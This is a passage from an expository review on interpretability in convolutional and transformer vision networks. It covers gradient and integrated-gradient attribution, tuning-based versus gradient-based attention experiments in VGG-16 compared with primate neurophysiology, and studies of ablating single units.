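Here $h_j$ is the activity of unit *j*, *y* is the output, and $h'_j$ is a baseline that represents the unit's absence, usually zero. A unit with a large gradient but no activity gets a contribution of zero. The estimate is exact for a linear readout. In the two-unit example from the previous section, a bathtub with *d* = 3 gave responses of 2 and 2.5, and the weights were 2 and −2. The contributions are therefore 4 and −5, which sum to the output, −1.

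*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) compares a unit's activity with its relevance, a related measure of how much the unit contributes to the output. For one strongly active neuron, the correlation between the two was 0.547. A unit can respond strongly to an image and still have no relevance, for instance if the next neuron's summed input is negative, which makes that neuron's output zero.

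Multiplying the gradient by the activity does not solve the problem of saturation. Suppose a toaster score equals a unit's activity up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the activity is 2, the gradient is 0, so the estimated contribution is also 0, yet removing the unit would lower the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual activity. Melander and colleagues give a version for the units within a network:

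$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(\mathbf{h}' + \alpha(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{h}')\big)}{\partial h_j}\,d\alpha$$

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activity, and bold letters stand for all the units in the layer. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the activity of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which equals the drop in output when the unit is removed. In general, the contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, a property called completeness. Another version, often called conductance, gradually changes the input image instead of the layer's activity and measures how much of the effect passes through each unit.

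These contributions depend on the choice of baseline. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the unit in the saturated example would have a contribution of 0. The contributions also don't always predict the effect of an ablation. If two units each have an activity of 1 and the score is their sum capped at 1, integrated gradients give each unit a contribution of 0.5, but removing either one alone leaves the score at 1.

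Contributions are also a poor substitute for gradient values in a comparison with tuning, because they include the unit's activity as a factor. If a unit has a fixed positive weight, its contribution correlates perfectly with its response by construction. Lindsay and Miller's gradient values do not include the activity as a factor.

### Newer networks

VGG-16 dates from 2014, and every signal in it passes through each layer in turn. Many later networks have skip connections, which carry signals past one or more layers. Lindsay and Miller point out that their results depend on a layer's distance from the classifier, which is harder to define in networks with skip connections. The journal's reviewers raised a broader doubt, citing studies in which convolutional networks classified objects by very different features from those people use.

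No study appears to have repeated the correlation between tuning and gradient values in a newer vision network. In the closest work, Melander and colleagues compared units' activity with their contributions, which they calculated using integrated gradients in ResNet-50 for 50,000 photographs. They searched for groups of maps that tended to contribute together and, separately, for groups that tended to be active together. For each category, they removed the leading maps of the group most closely associated with it. The network lost its ability to recognize the category after fewer removals when groups were chosen by contribution than when they were chosen by activity.

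Melander and colleagues also studied a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. In the deeper half of the network, removing the parts of the residual stream whose activity was most closely associated with a category harmed classification of other categories more than classification of that category. They suggest that these parts carry information about a category while opposing it. The association between activity and category nevertheless grew stronger with depth. Activity became a worse guide to function in the transformer's last layers, unlike tuning in VGG-16, which became a better guide towards the output.

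That result comes from only six trials per layer, each using ten categories and ten images per category. The parts of a residual stream also differ somewhat from feature maps as units. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) note in *IRIS*, a study of orientation tuning in vision transformers, that the stream has no privileged set of axes, so rotating it need not change what the network computes. The neurons inside each layer do have fixed axes, and for them Melander and colleagues found no such reversal. In the last layers, however, removing groups of these neurons chosen by either activity or contribution did not specifically harm the category.

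In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) set the most active neuron in every layer to zero for each image. In three transformers trained on labelled images, this changed accuracy by at most 0.16%. When they instead chose the neurons with a form of integrated gradients, accuracy fell by 2.4% to 5.3%. Doubling the activity of the most active neurons slightly reduced accuracy, while doubling that of the gradient-chosen neurons raised it by 2% to 5%. The gradient method had an advantage because it used each image's correct label to find neurons that supported that label. Also, the most active neurons were chosen by their response to a single image, and a neuron can respond strongly to a toaster without preferring toasters.

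Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, tested selectivity in a transformer that reconstructs radar images. Such images suffer from speckle, a grainy noise, and 36 of the network's neurons responded selectively to it. Giving these neurons the activity they would have had for a clean image of the same scene made the reconstruction slightly worse. Singh and Krishna also ranked first-layer neurons by the gradient of the reconstruction score multiplied by the change in activity that the speckle had caused. Restoring the top 64 to their clean-image activity recovered 44.7% of the lost accuracy in new scenes, compared with at most 5.1% for 64 neurons chosen at random.

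In deeper layers, Singh and Krishna compared the two rankings by restoring equal numbers of neurons from each. Restoring the neurons with the highest gradient-based scores recovered 18.8% of the loss, while restoring the most selective ones made it 3.1% worse. The gradient ranking had some built-in advantage because it used the same score that the experiment measured. That advantage does not explain why restoring the selective neurons failed to repair the damage from the noise, even though those neurons responded to it.

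## Boosting units by tuning or by gradient: attention experiments

If gradient values describe a map's function better than tuning values do, adjusting the maps by their gradient values should help the network more than adjusting them by their tuning values. Lindsay and Miller tested this using a theory of visual attention, a process in which the brain raises the activity of some neurons and lowers that of others.

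### The feature similarity gain model

When someone searches a cluttered table for a blue phone, neurons that respond to blue may become more active. Treue and Martinez-Trujillo described such changes in 1999 with the feature similarity gain model. In this model, attention multiplies each neuron's response by a factor that depends on how much the neuron prefers the attended feature. The factor strengthens the responses of neurons that prefer the feature and weakens those of neurons that prefer something very different. It applies across the whole visual field, including places the person is not attending to. The model treats location as another feature, so attending to a place boosts the neurons that respond to that place.

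Lindsay and Miller built the model into VGG-16 by changing how steeply each element's response rises with its input:

$$x = (1 + \beta T_c)\,[I]_+$$

Here $I$ is the element's summed input, $[I]_+$ is that input with negative values replaced by zero, $T_c$ is the map's tuning value for the attended category, and $\beta$ is the strength of attention. Every element of a map gets the same factor. If a map has tuning values of 1.5 for toasters and −0.5 for bathtubs, and $\beta$ is 0.5, attending to toasters multiplies its activity by 1.75 and attending to bathtubs multiplies it by 0.75. Gradient-based attention replaces the tuning value with the map's gradient value, divided by the largest gradient value in its layer.

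### Finding objects in cluttered images

Lindsay and Miller replaced the network's final layer with twenty yes-or-no classifiers, each detecting whether one category was present in an image, and trained them on ordinary photographs. The test images were harder, consisting of either two photographs overlaid transparently or four photographs in a two-by-two array. Half of the test images contained the category, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Without attention, the network's accuracy was 64.4% on overlaid images and 55.6% on arrays.

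Tuning-based attention at the last convolutional layer raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on overlaid images, to about 83%, and by 22.8 points on arrays, to about 78%. The gains were smaller at earlier layers. Lindsay and Miller chose the best strength for each layer and category, which could inflate any method's results, but scaling all the maps equally did not produce the improvement. Reversing the signs of the tuning values made performance worse. Boosting units by preference can therefore work very well, at least close to the output.

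Gradient-based attention reached the same peak as tuning-based attention at the last layers. It did significantly better in the middle of the network, at layers 5 to 8 for overlaid images and 5 to 9 for arrays. This fits the finding that tuning and gradient values agree better in later layers. But the difference was not significant in the first four layers, where the values agree least. This may be because attention multiplied every position in a map by the same factor, so opposite effects in different parts of the map could again cancel.

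The comparison favoured gradients in one respect, because Lindsay and Miller calculated them for the yes-or-no classifiers themselves, using images of the same kind as the test images, whereas the tuning values came from ordinary photographs. But it also put gradients at a disadvantage. Changing a multiplier alters a unit's activity in proportion to how active the unit already is, so the best small changes to the multipliers depend on activity times gradient, not on the gradient alone. This form of gradient-based attention was therefore probably not the best possible for the network.

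The results for gratings were similar but less clear. When the network had to detect an orientation, tuning-based attention helped most at layer 10, where it added 14.4 points. Gradient-based attention did better in the middle layers, but the difference was significant only at layer 7.

### More hits and more false alarms

Stronger attention can make a network report an object more often without making it better at detecting that object. As Lindsay and Miller increased the strength of attention at the last convolutional layer, the network at first detected many more of the objects that were present, with only a modest rise in false alarms. At higher strengths, false alarms rose faster, and overall performance eventually fell below its level without attention.

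Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the observer's evidence distinguishes images with the target from images without it, and the criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before answering yes. In a task where the network had to find an orientation in one quarter of the image, attending to the orientation lowered the criterion more than attending to the quarter did, but raised sensitivity less. Feature-based attention pushed the activity for every image towards the attended category, even for images that did not contain it, whether Lindsay and Miller used tuning or gradient values.

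Lindsay and Miller also asked whether changes of a realistic size could affect performance. At roughly the strength that worked best in the later layers, attention changed a map's activity by 28.5% on average. Martinez-Trujillo and Treue (2004) had found changes of about 7% in the middle temporal area (MT), a motion-specialized region of the monkey's visual cortex. But the network without attention is more like an animal passively viewing a screen than one engaged in a task. When Lindsay and Miller matched the network's hits and false alarms to those of people with and without a cue, a difference of about 5% in activity was enough. The network needed a change of about 12% to match how much attention improved monkeys' detection of orientation changes, but the monkeys' firing rates in V4, an intermediate visual area, had risen by only 3.6%. Changes elsewhere in the brain, or in the correlations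 between neurons, may account for the rest of the improvement.

### Why the boosts change as they spread

To find out why tuning-based attention worked less well in the middle layers, Lindsay and Miller applied attention at one layer and recorded the activity of maps at the others while the network viewed gratings that filled the image. For each map, they divided the response to an attended orientation by the response to the same image without attention, then ordered these ratios from the map's most preferred orientation to its least preferred. If attention follows the feature similarity gain model, the ratio should be above 1 for preferred orientations and fall as preference declines.

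With tuning-based attention, the maps showed this pattern at the layer where Lindsay and Miller applied it, because the method imposes it there. The pattern faded over later layers, because boosting the maps that prefer an orientation at one layer does not reliably boost the maps that prefer it at later ones. Attention to a category at one layer could even counteract attention to it at a later layer. Applying attention at all layers at once, at a tenth of the usual range of strengths, was no better than applying it at the best single layer. The journal's reviewers objected that a tenth might not be the best choice, so this result does not rule out a larger benefit from a better combination.

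Lindsay and Miller see a parallel in a human study by Peelen and Kastner (2011), in which people looked for objects in natural scenes. Preparatory activity related to the target category was associated with better performance when it occurred in object-selective cortex, but with worse performance when it occurred in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

Gradient-based attention showed the reverse. At the layer where Lindsay and Miller applied it, the changes in activity did not look much like those predicted by the feature similarity gain model, but the resemblance grew as the changes spread and was clear by the final layer. The two-unit example shows how this can happen. Both units prefer toasters, and the output is 2 × (unit 1 − unit 2). Following the gradient, we raise unit 1 by 0.1 and lower unit 2 by 0.1, which raises the output by 0.4. Unit 2 becomes less active even though it prefers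 toasters, which contradicts the model. But the output also prefers toasters and becomes more active, so someone recording only from the output would conclude that attention boosts units according to their preferences.

Finding the pattern predicted by the feature similarity gain model in one brain area does not show that attention targets neurons there by their tuning. The attention signal may have arrived at an earlier area and followed a different rule there.

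The spread of attention might also explain a disagreement among physiologists. Under a rival account, the feature matching model, attention strengthens a neuron's response whenever the stimulus in its receptive field matches the attended one, whatever the neuron prefers. Some maps in VGG-16 behaved this way just one layer after the layer where Lindsay and Miller applied attention by tuning. Recordings from different sites could therefore support different models even if attention enters the system in only one way.

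Lindsay and Miller also tried a measure of attention based on the network's decisions. They averaged the activity for images that the network had classified as containing an orientation, to get a direction associated with answering yes. They then measured how far attention moved a layer's activity towards that direction. This measure predicted improvements in detection better than the fit to the feature similarity gain model, particularly in early layers. In their reply to the reviewers, however, they called the results modest.

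### Whether a brain could follow the gradient

The reviewers' main biological objection was that gradient-based attention needs information a brain may not have. They asked how the brain areas involved in decisions could access gradients.

Lindsay and Miller replied that a brain could learn suitable feedback connections without calculating gradients. Suppose a neuron in an early area helps make a neuron in a later area fire, and the later neuron has a feedback connection to the early one. The early neuron, which receives the feedback, fires first. Many connections in the brain weaken when the receiving neuron fires first. If these feedback connections strengthened instead, each later neuron would come to target the cells that had caused it to fire. In the published paper, Lindsay and Miller add that it is harder to see how later areas could learn to target neurons by their tuning.

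That last point is debatable, because a learning rule that depends on which neurons are active together, or in close succession, can fail to distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it. In the two-unit example, unit 2 tends to be more active when the output is high, even though raising unit 2 lowers the output. Such a rule would strengthen the feedback to unit 2, in line with its tuning but against its gradient. To learn the gradient, the rule would have to separate the effect of unit 2's own fluctuations from the signal it shares with unit 1. It would also have to produce different feedback for different tasks, since a map's gradient values change with the task.

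### What attention favours in animals and people

The feature similarity gain model has experimental support, but much of it comes from averages over many neurons. Lindsay and Miller note that Martinez-Trujillo and Treue's (2004) study, which tested several motion directions, reported only population averages. Other studies compared only each neuron's most and least preferred stimuli. Such results can show that preference matters overall, but not that it determines how strongly attention affects each cell.

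For single cells, Lindsay and Miller cite a correlation of 0.52 between tuning and attentional modulation from *Responses of neurons in inferior temporal cortex during memory-guided visual search* (Chelazzi, Duncan and colleagues, 1998). They describe the cells as V4 neurons, but the 1998 study examined inferior temporal cortex, a later area. The group published its V4 recordings in *Responses of neurons in macaque area V4 during memory-guided visual search* (Chelazzi, Miller and colleagues, 2001), so either the area or the citation is wrong.

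A correlation of 0.52 between tuning and modulation leaves about 73% of the variation in modulation unexplained by tuning, whichever brain area it describes. Tuning and gradient values correlate at about 0.5 in the late layers of VGG-16, so attention that followed the gradient exactly would produce a similar correlation with tuning there. But the 0.52 correlation does not show that attention follows gradients, because measurement error would also lower it.

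Ruff and Born (2015) compared tuning strength with attentional modulation cell by cell in MT. They found a correlation, particularly for binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that gives an impression of depth. Lindsay and Miller describe this correlation as relatively weak. Local connections also influence how attention affects a neuron. Ni, Ray and Maunsell (2012) found that attention's effect depended as much on normalization, the scaling down of a neuron's response by activity in surrounding neurons, as on tuning.

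Brain imaging in people has given mixed results. *Attention Alters Population Spatial Frequency Tuning* measured the spatial frequency, or fineness of pattern, to which small volumes of tissue in areas V1 to V3 responded most. When people attended to a particular frequency, the peaks shifted towards it, as would happen if attention boosted the neurons in each volume that preferred that frequency. *Effects of Spatial and Feature Attention on Disparity-Rendered Structure-From-Motion Stimuli* found no sign of the global boost that the model predicts. People attended to one of two rotating cylinders on opposite sides of the screen, and the response to the unattended cylinder was the same whether or not the two rotated in the same direction. Since each measurement combines the activity of many neurons, a small effect on some of them could have gone unnoticed.

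### Informative neurons and preferring neurons

In some tasks, it helps more to boost neurons that prefer something other than the target. Suppose a neuron prefers upward motion, fires 100 times a second for it, and has a bell-shaped tuning curve with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. If the motion turns by 5 degrees, the neuron's rate falls by less than 1. A neuron with the same tuning width that prefers a direction 45 degrees away fires only about 61 times a second for upward motion, but the same turn changes its rate by about 7, because upward motion falls on the steep part of its curve. An observer trying to detect small turns would therefore do better to boost the second neuron.

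Navalpakkam and Itti developed this idea mathematically in *Search goal tunes visual features optimally* (2007). In their theory, the best boosts depend on the distracting objects as well as the target, because the aim is to make the target stand out. They concluded that simply boosting neurons that represent the target's features is suboptimal, and they inferred from behavioural tests that people do not do this. Scolari, Byers and Serences (2012) likewise found evidence that attention can favour informative neurons over those that prefer the target.

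In *Strategic deployment of feature-based attentional gain in primate visual cortex*, Kozyrev, Daliri and colleagues (2019) looked for this in single MT neurons. Two monkeys viewed two patterns of dots moving in directions 120 degrees apart, both in the part of the screen the neuron responded to. The monkeys kept their gaze on a central spot. In one condition they watched for a change in that spot, and in the other they attended to one pattern and released a lever when its speed or direction briefly changed. The researchers varied the directions in steps of 30 degrees and compared the neuron's responses in the two conditions.

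On average across 89 neurons, attention had its greatest effect on neurons that preferred a direction to one side of the target's. The feature similarity gain model, which fixes the greatest boost at the target direction, fitted the data significantly worse than a version in which the peak could move. In the averaged fit of that version, the peak was about 42 degrees from the target direction, on the side away from the distracting pattern.

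Of the 74 neurons with results clear enough to classify, 30 had a peak near the target direction, 27 had one shifted away from the distractor, and 17 had one shifted towards it. Kozyrev and colleagues think the monkeys changed strategy between recording sessions, because neurons recorded at the same time tended to fall into the same or neighbouring groups, and none of the 13 simultaneously recorded pairs had opposite shifts. However, the monkeys' performance did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is no firm evidence that the shifts helped them.

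The steep part of the tuning curve was also probably not much more useful in this task, because the changes in direction were 45 degrees, not 5. In the example above, a 45-degree turn lowers the first neuron's rate by 39, and it raises the second's by 39 or lowers it by 47, depending on which way the motion turns. The first neuron is therefore almost as informative as the second. Separating the target from the distractor could still explain why many peaks shifted away from the distractor, but not why others shifted towards it.

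Even clear evidence that attention favours informative neurons would count only against a strict link between preference and attention, and would not show that attention follows gradient values. Neurons that prefer directions on either side of the target are equally informative for telling a small clockwise turn from a small anticlockwise one. Scaling up the responses of both groups increases the difference between them. Attention that followed gradient values for "clockwise" would instead raise activity in one group and lower it in the other.

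### One cue and two tasks

Lindsay and Miller proposed an experiment to separate the two accounts. An animal would perform the two grating tasks they had given the network, detecting an orientation and reporting the colour of the grating with that orientation. In both tasks, a cue would indicate which orientation to attend to, and experimenters would record from the same neurons.

The cue and the neurons' tuning are the same in both tasks, so the feature similarity gain model predicts the same changes in activity. If attention follows gradients, the changes should differ between the tasks, as the gradient values did in VGG-16. The experiment is feasible because testing this prediction does not require calculating gradients in a brain.

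It is unclear whether anyone has done this exact experiment, but some earlier studies made related comparisons. *Attention selects informative neural populations in human V1* (2012) compared judgements of orientation with judgements of contrast. In the orientation task, attention had its greatest effect on neurons tuned 20 degrees from the target orientation. In the contrast task, the enhancement was spread more broadly. A function-based account predicts this kind of dependence on the task. But the feature similarity gain model would also predict a different pattern in the contrast task if people judging contrast were not attending to orientation, and they may not have been. Lindsay and Miller's design avoids this problem by making orientation the cue in both tasks.

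The monkeys in Kozyrev and colleagues' study always saw a cue moving in the target's direction. About two thirds of the data came from changes in direction and one third from changes in speed, and the results did not differ between the two. If the monkeys knew which kind of change to expect, this favours attention that follows the cue over attention that adapts to the judgement, but it is weak evidence if they had to watch for both.

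*Attention to the color of a moving stimulus modulates motion-signal processing* also found that attention can affect neurons that seem poorly matched to the task. Attending to the colour of a moving stimulus altered responses in MT, where neurons are specialized for motion. The paper presents this as evidence for a unified attentional system. If attention targets only the neurons that a judgement needs, the result is hard to explain unless MT neurons also help with judging colour.

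The choice of brain area would matter in the two-task experiment. In VGG-16, gradient-based attention looked like tuning-based attention by the final layer in the detection task, so recordings from a late visual area might not distinguish the two accounts. An earlier area would give a clearer test, though attention's effects there tend to be weaker and appear later in the response.

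## Removing single units from trained networks

Attention experiments scale the activity of many units by modest amounts. Ablation is a blunter method because it removes a unit completely. In 2018 two groups used it to test whether image classifiers depend more on selective units than on others. Their results were compatible, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions.

### Selectivity and overall damage

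Morcos and colleagues tested three classifiers: a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes; and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They computed each unit's class selectivity index, then removed the unit by fixing its activity at zero for every image. They recorded how much this raised the loss, the network's average error, on images outside the training set. If networks rely mainly on selective units, removing those units should raise the loss most.

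In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. A rank correlation compares the order of the units on two measures and ignores the sizes of the gaps. Removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the less selective units tended to matter more. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues also analysed each layer separately and found that most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, while the later layers showed no relationship.

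The selectivity index misses some kinds of information, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiments with mutual information. This measures how much a unit's response reduces uncertainty about the class, whichever classes the unit distinguishes. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of a unit's importance, though the results were slightly less consistent, with some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

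Engineers who shrink networks by deleting units had found that the summed size of a filter's weights helps predict how much removing it will hurt performance. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between selectivity and this sum in the ImageNet network, and a negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network.

Morcos and colleagues concluded from these experiments that methods for analysing highly selective units, or for finding the image a unit responds to most, "may be misleading". An optimized image can accurately show what a unit responds to, but the results show that it is poor evidence of how much the network needs the unit. Morcos and colleagues limited the warning to selectivity for classes because they had not measured selectivity for simpler features such as edges.

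"On the importance of single directions for generalization" (Morcos et al., 2018) suggested, from indirect evidence, that highly selective units might harm a network. Batch normalization, a training method that keeps each unit's activity within a standard range, usually improves networks, and in the paper's experiments it made units less selective and more informative about several classes at once. But batch normalization changes much else about a network, so its benefits need not come from lower selectivity.

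### Damage to a single class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. They trained AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier, to recognize 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 points for bedrooms.

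The test set had 73,000 photographs, 200 of each kind of place. A fall of 0.2 points in overall accuracy means about 146 fewer photographs classified correctly, and two of the 365 classes, youth hostels and bedrooms, account for 76 of these, or roughly half. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

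Averaging over classes also limits the damage that removing a very selective unit can do. The units in these networks never have negative activity, so a unit with a selectivity index of 1 has zero activity for every image outside its preferred class, and fixing it at zero changes nothing for those images. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then gets every image of the preferred class wrong. This limit doesn't apply to an unselective unit, which is active for images of many classes. Morcos and colleagues measured loss, which has no fixed limit because a confident mistake can add any amount to it, but they too averaged over all the classes. The measure therefore explains some of the missing correlation.

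Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity did not predict how much overall damage its removal caused. Removing more selective units did slightly less damage. However, the largest drop in accuracy for any one class rose with selectivity, a correlation they described as particularly strong. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier ablation study, put this correlation at about 0.22 and described it as relatively weak. Their description fits the number better, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation. They noted that some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

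### The random-rotation control

After almost any disturbance to a network, the largest accuracy loss among 365 classes will look substantial, because some class is bound to do badly by chance. Suppose removing a unit changes whether the network correctly classifies 10 of the 200 images in each class, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Overall accuracy would stay about the same, but the worst-affected class would typically lose about 4 percentage points.

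Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by removing random directions as well as units. They rotated the layer's activity at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated everything back. For example, if two units respond with 3 and 1, a rotation by 45 degrees gives coordinates of about 2.8 and 1.4. Setting the first coordinate to zero and undoing the rotation leaves responses of 1 and −1. This removes the activity the two units share and keeps their difference, so it damages both units a little without deleting either.

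In both AlexNet and an 18-layer network of more recent design, the largest losses on single classes were greater when units were removed than when random directions were removed. Chance cannot explain this difference, because the random directions had the same opportunity to produce a large loss on some class by chance. Individual units in these networks therefore carry information concentrated on a few classes. However, the control does not compare selective units with unselective ones, so the case for selectivity still depends on the weak correlation.

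### Why the favourite class may escape

A correlation between selectivity and the largest loss does not show that the class damaged most is the one the unit prefers. To test how well preferences identify that class, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used a unit's selectivity for all 365 classes to predict which class would be damaged most by removing the unit. They trained it on units from three copies of AlexNet, each trained from a different random start, and it was correct for 38.1% of units from two further copies.

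Using the unit's correlation with the network's predictions instead gave 38.3%, and using its match with labelled visual concepts such as "bed" gave 38.7%. The two test networks had 512 units in this layer (256 each), so the best and worst of these three results differ by three units.

The classifier correctly predicted the most damaged class for 38.1% of units and failed for about three in five. Random guessing would be right less than 0.3% of the time, so preferences clearly contain information about function. But this comparison overstates how much, because some classes are more fragile than others and a trained classifier can learn to name those often. The 38.1% also doesn't measure how often a unit's preferred class was the one most damaged, because the classifier could learn to predict a different class.

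In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) show how much the effect of removing units can vary between classes. They trained small convolutional networks on digits, Japanese characters and items of clothing, then removed a random half of the units in one layer at a time. In the digit network, accuracy fell most for 7 and least for 3, averaged over 100 random choices of units. In the Japanese character network, removing units from the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 points for one character and by 0.4 points for another.

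Removing a unit can make a network fail on one class while it still recognizes the class the unit prefers. Suppose a unit that prefers bedrooms adds 2 to the lead "bedroom" has over its nearest rival when the network sees a bedroom, and adds 1 to the lead of "youth hostel" when it sees a youth hostel. If "bedroom" usually wins by 5 and "youth hostel" by 0.5, removing the unit leaves "bedroom" ahead by 3 but puts "youth hostel" behind by 0.5, so the network still recognizes bedrooms but misclassifies youth hostels.

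The interpretation of Zhou and colleagues' examples also depends on how an experimenter describes a unit's preference. "Bed" is not one of the 365 classes, but describing a unit as preferring beds makes it easy to see why removing it reduced accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels. In a network trained on ImageNet, they removed a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background, and accuracy fell most on classes including ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. A feature such as white lettering may explain that list better than any preferred class.

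### Comparing units within a layer

Selectivity usually increases with depth, while removing a unit from an early layer usually does more damage. Pooling all the units in a network can therefore reverse a relationship that holds within each layer, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose two units in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers performance by 4 and 6 points, respectively. Two units in the second layer have selectivities of 0.5 and 0.6, and removing them lowers performance by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage, yet the correlation between selectivity and damage across all four units is about −0.8.

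In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked the units of fully connected networks, which have no feature maps, by mutual information and by a version of selectivity. They then removed units cumulatively from the top or bottom of each ranking and averaged the results over 35 to 50 networks for each design. When they ranked all the units of a digit-recognition network together, removing those with the least information about the class did more harm than removing units at random. The lowest-ranked units were mostly in the first layer, where they supplied general features that the second layer needed. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative or most selective units generally did the most harm.

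Amjad and colleagues concluded that Simpson's paradox reconciled their results with those of Morcos and colleagues, but it probably explains only part of the difference. Morcos and colleagues had also analysed each layer separately, and found a negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones. Batch normalization may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found no clear link in their own networks when they trained them with it. However, the two studies also used different kinds of network and removed units in different ways.

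Inactive units can inflate the positive correlation within a layer between units' selectivity and the effect of removing them. In one of Amjad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 units in the third hidden layer ever responded. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, and removing the other 180 made no difference. Inactive units have no selectivity and removing them has no effect, so a layer with many of them will show a strong correlation even if selectivity doesn't predict the effect of removing active units.

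### Selectivity for simple features

Early layers respond to edges and colours, so their selectivity for classes may be irrelevant. Amjad and colleagues describe an experiment by Ukita that measured orientation selectivity instead. Removing strongly orientation-selective filters from a network's early layers harmed classification more than removing unselective ones. Removing filters from deeper layers had little effect.

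This need not conflict with Lindsay and Miller's finding that orientation tuning and gradient values correlated negatively in the early layers of VGG-16, because the two studies tested different things. Lindsay and Miller compared the orientations a unit prefers with those it helps to detect. Ukita tested whether the filters sharply tuned to any orientation are the ones an object classifier needs. A filter could be essential for recognizing toasters and still make the network less likely to report the orientation that the filter prefers.

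Training can also change how much units with similar tuning matter in networks that perform the same task. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* compares a standard ImageNet classifier with one whose training imitated the development of infants' vision. The researchers removed the first-layer units that were least sensitive to colour, or those that preferred the coarsest patterns, and compared the damage with that from removing units with the opposite tuning. The difference in damage was greater in the developmental network.

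### Selectivity and strength of response

The selectivity index is a ratio, so it ignores how strongly a unit responds. A unit with a mean response of 0.02 to toasters and 0.002 to everything else has an index of 0.82, while a unit with means of 12 and 8 has an index of only 0.2. If the readout gives each unit a weight of 0.5 in the score for "toaster", removing the first unit lowers that score by 0.01 for a typical toaster, and removing the second lowers it by 6. The immediate effect of removing a unit depends on its response strength and its weight, and the index includes neither.

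In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested response strength and selectivity together in four ImageNet classifiers. For each class, they divided a layer's units into sixteen equal groups according to their selectivity for that class and their average activity. They then removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all the classes.

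Removing the group with the highest selectivity and activity did the most damage in all four networks. In AlexNet and VGG-16, removing any other group rarely made much difference. Removing equally selective groups with weaker activity did far less harm, so an average over all the selective units would mix strong effects with weak ones. Hayne and colleagues suggest this may explain the weak correlations in the earlier studies. The size of the effect again depended on the class. In AlexNet, removing the top group from the third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, but no removal pushed "junco", a kind of bird, down by more than 60.

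Activity probably matters partly because the method sets units to zero. This is a larger change for a very active unit than for a nearly silent one, so it should have a larger effect if the weights are similar. The experiment still shows that selectivity can be a useful guide when combined with response strength.

Meyes and colleagues studied single units and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They measured each unit's response preference with the class selectivity index. To measure the damage from removing a unit, they devised a matching index that uses each class's change in accuracy instead of its mean response. A unit has a high damage index if its removal affects one class much more than the others. They then drew maps that placed units with similar responses close together, and coloured the units by each index.

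The units most selective for a class were not reliably the ones whose removal affected that class most. Removing some units improved accuracy for a class. Meyes and colleagues concluded that neither a unit's activity, its selectivity, nor the effect of its removal was enough to describe its role.

Meyes and colleagues compared the two indices mostly by eye and did not report a correlation between them. The damage index can also exceed 1 when some classes gain, which the index for responses can never do. If one class loses 2 points and the others gain an average of 1.5, the damage index is (2 + 1.5) / (2 − 1.5) = 7. They rescaled the values to compensate. Their result is suggestive, but it does not establish how often preference and damage disagree.

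### What to put in a unit's place

Removing a unit means replacing its activity with something else, and the choice of replacement can change the result. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to toasters, which make up a tenth of the images, and with 0 to everything else, so its mean response is 1. The usual replacements would change its activity as follows.

| Replacement | Change for toasters | Change for other images |
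|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | None |
| The unit's mean | −9 | +1 |
| Its value for a randomly chosen image | −10 in nine cases out of ten, otherwise none | +10 in one case out of ten, otherwise none |

Setting this unit to zero is a natural way to remove it, since it is already silent for most images. Setting it to its mean would give it a value it never has and slightly change the network's activity on every image. For a unit that varies between 9 and 11, the mean disturbs the network less. Zero would remove about 10 from the input to later units on every image, and the network may then fail because such low activity never occurred in training, rather than because the unit's information is missing.

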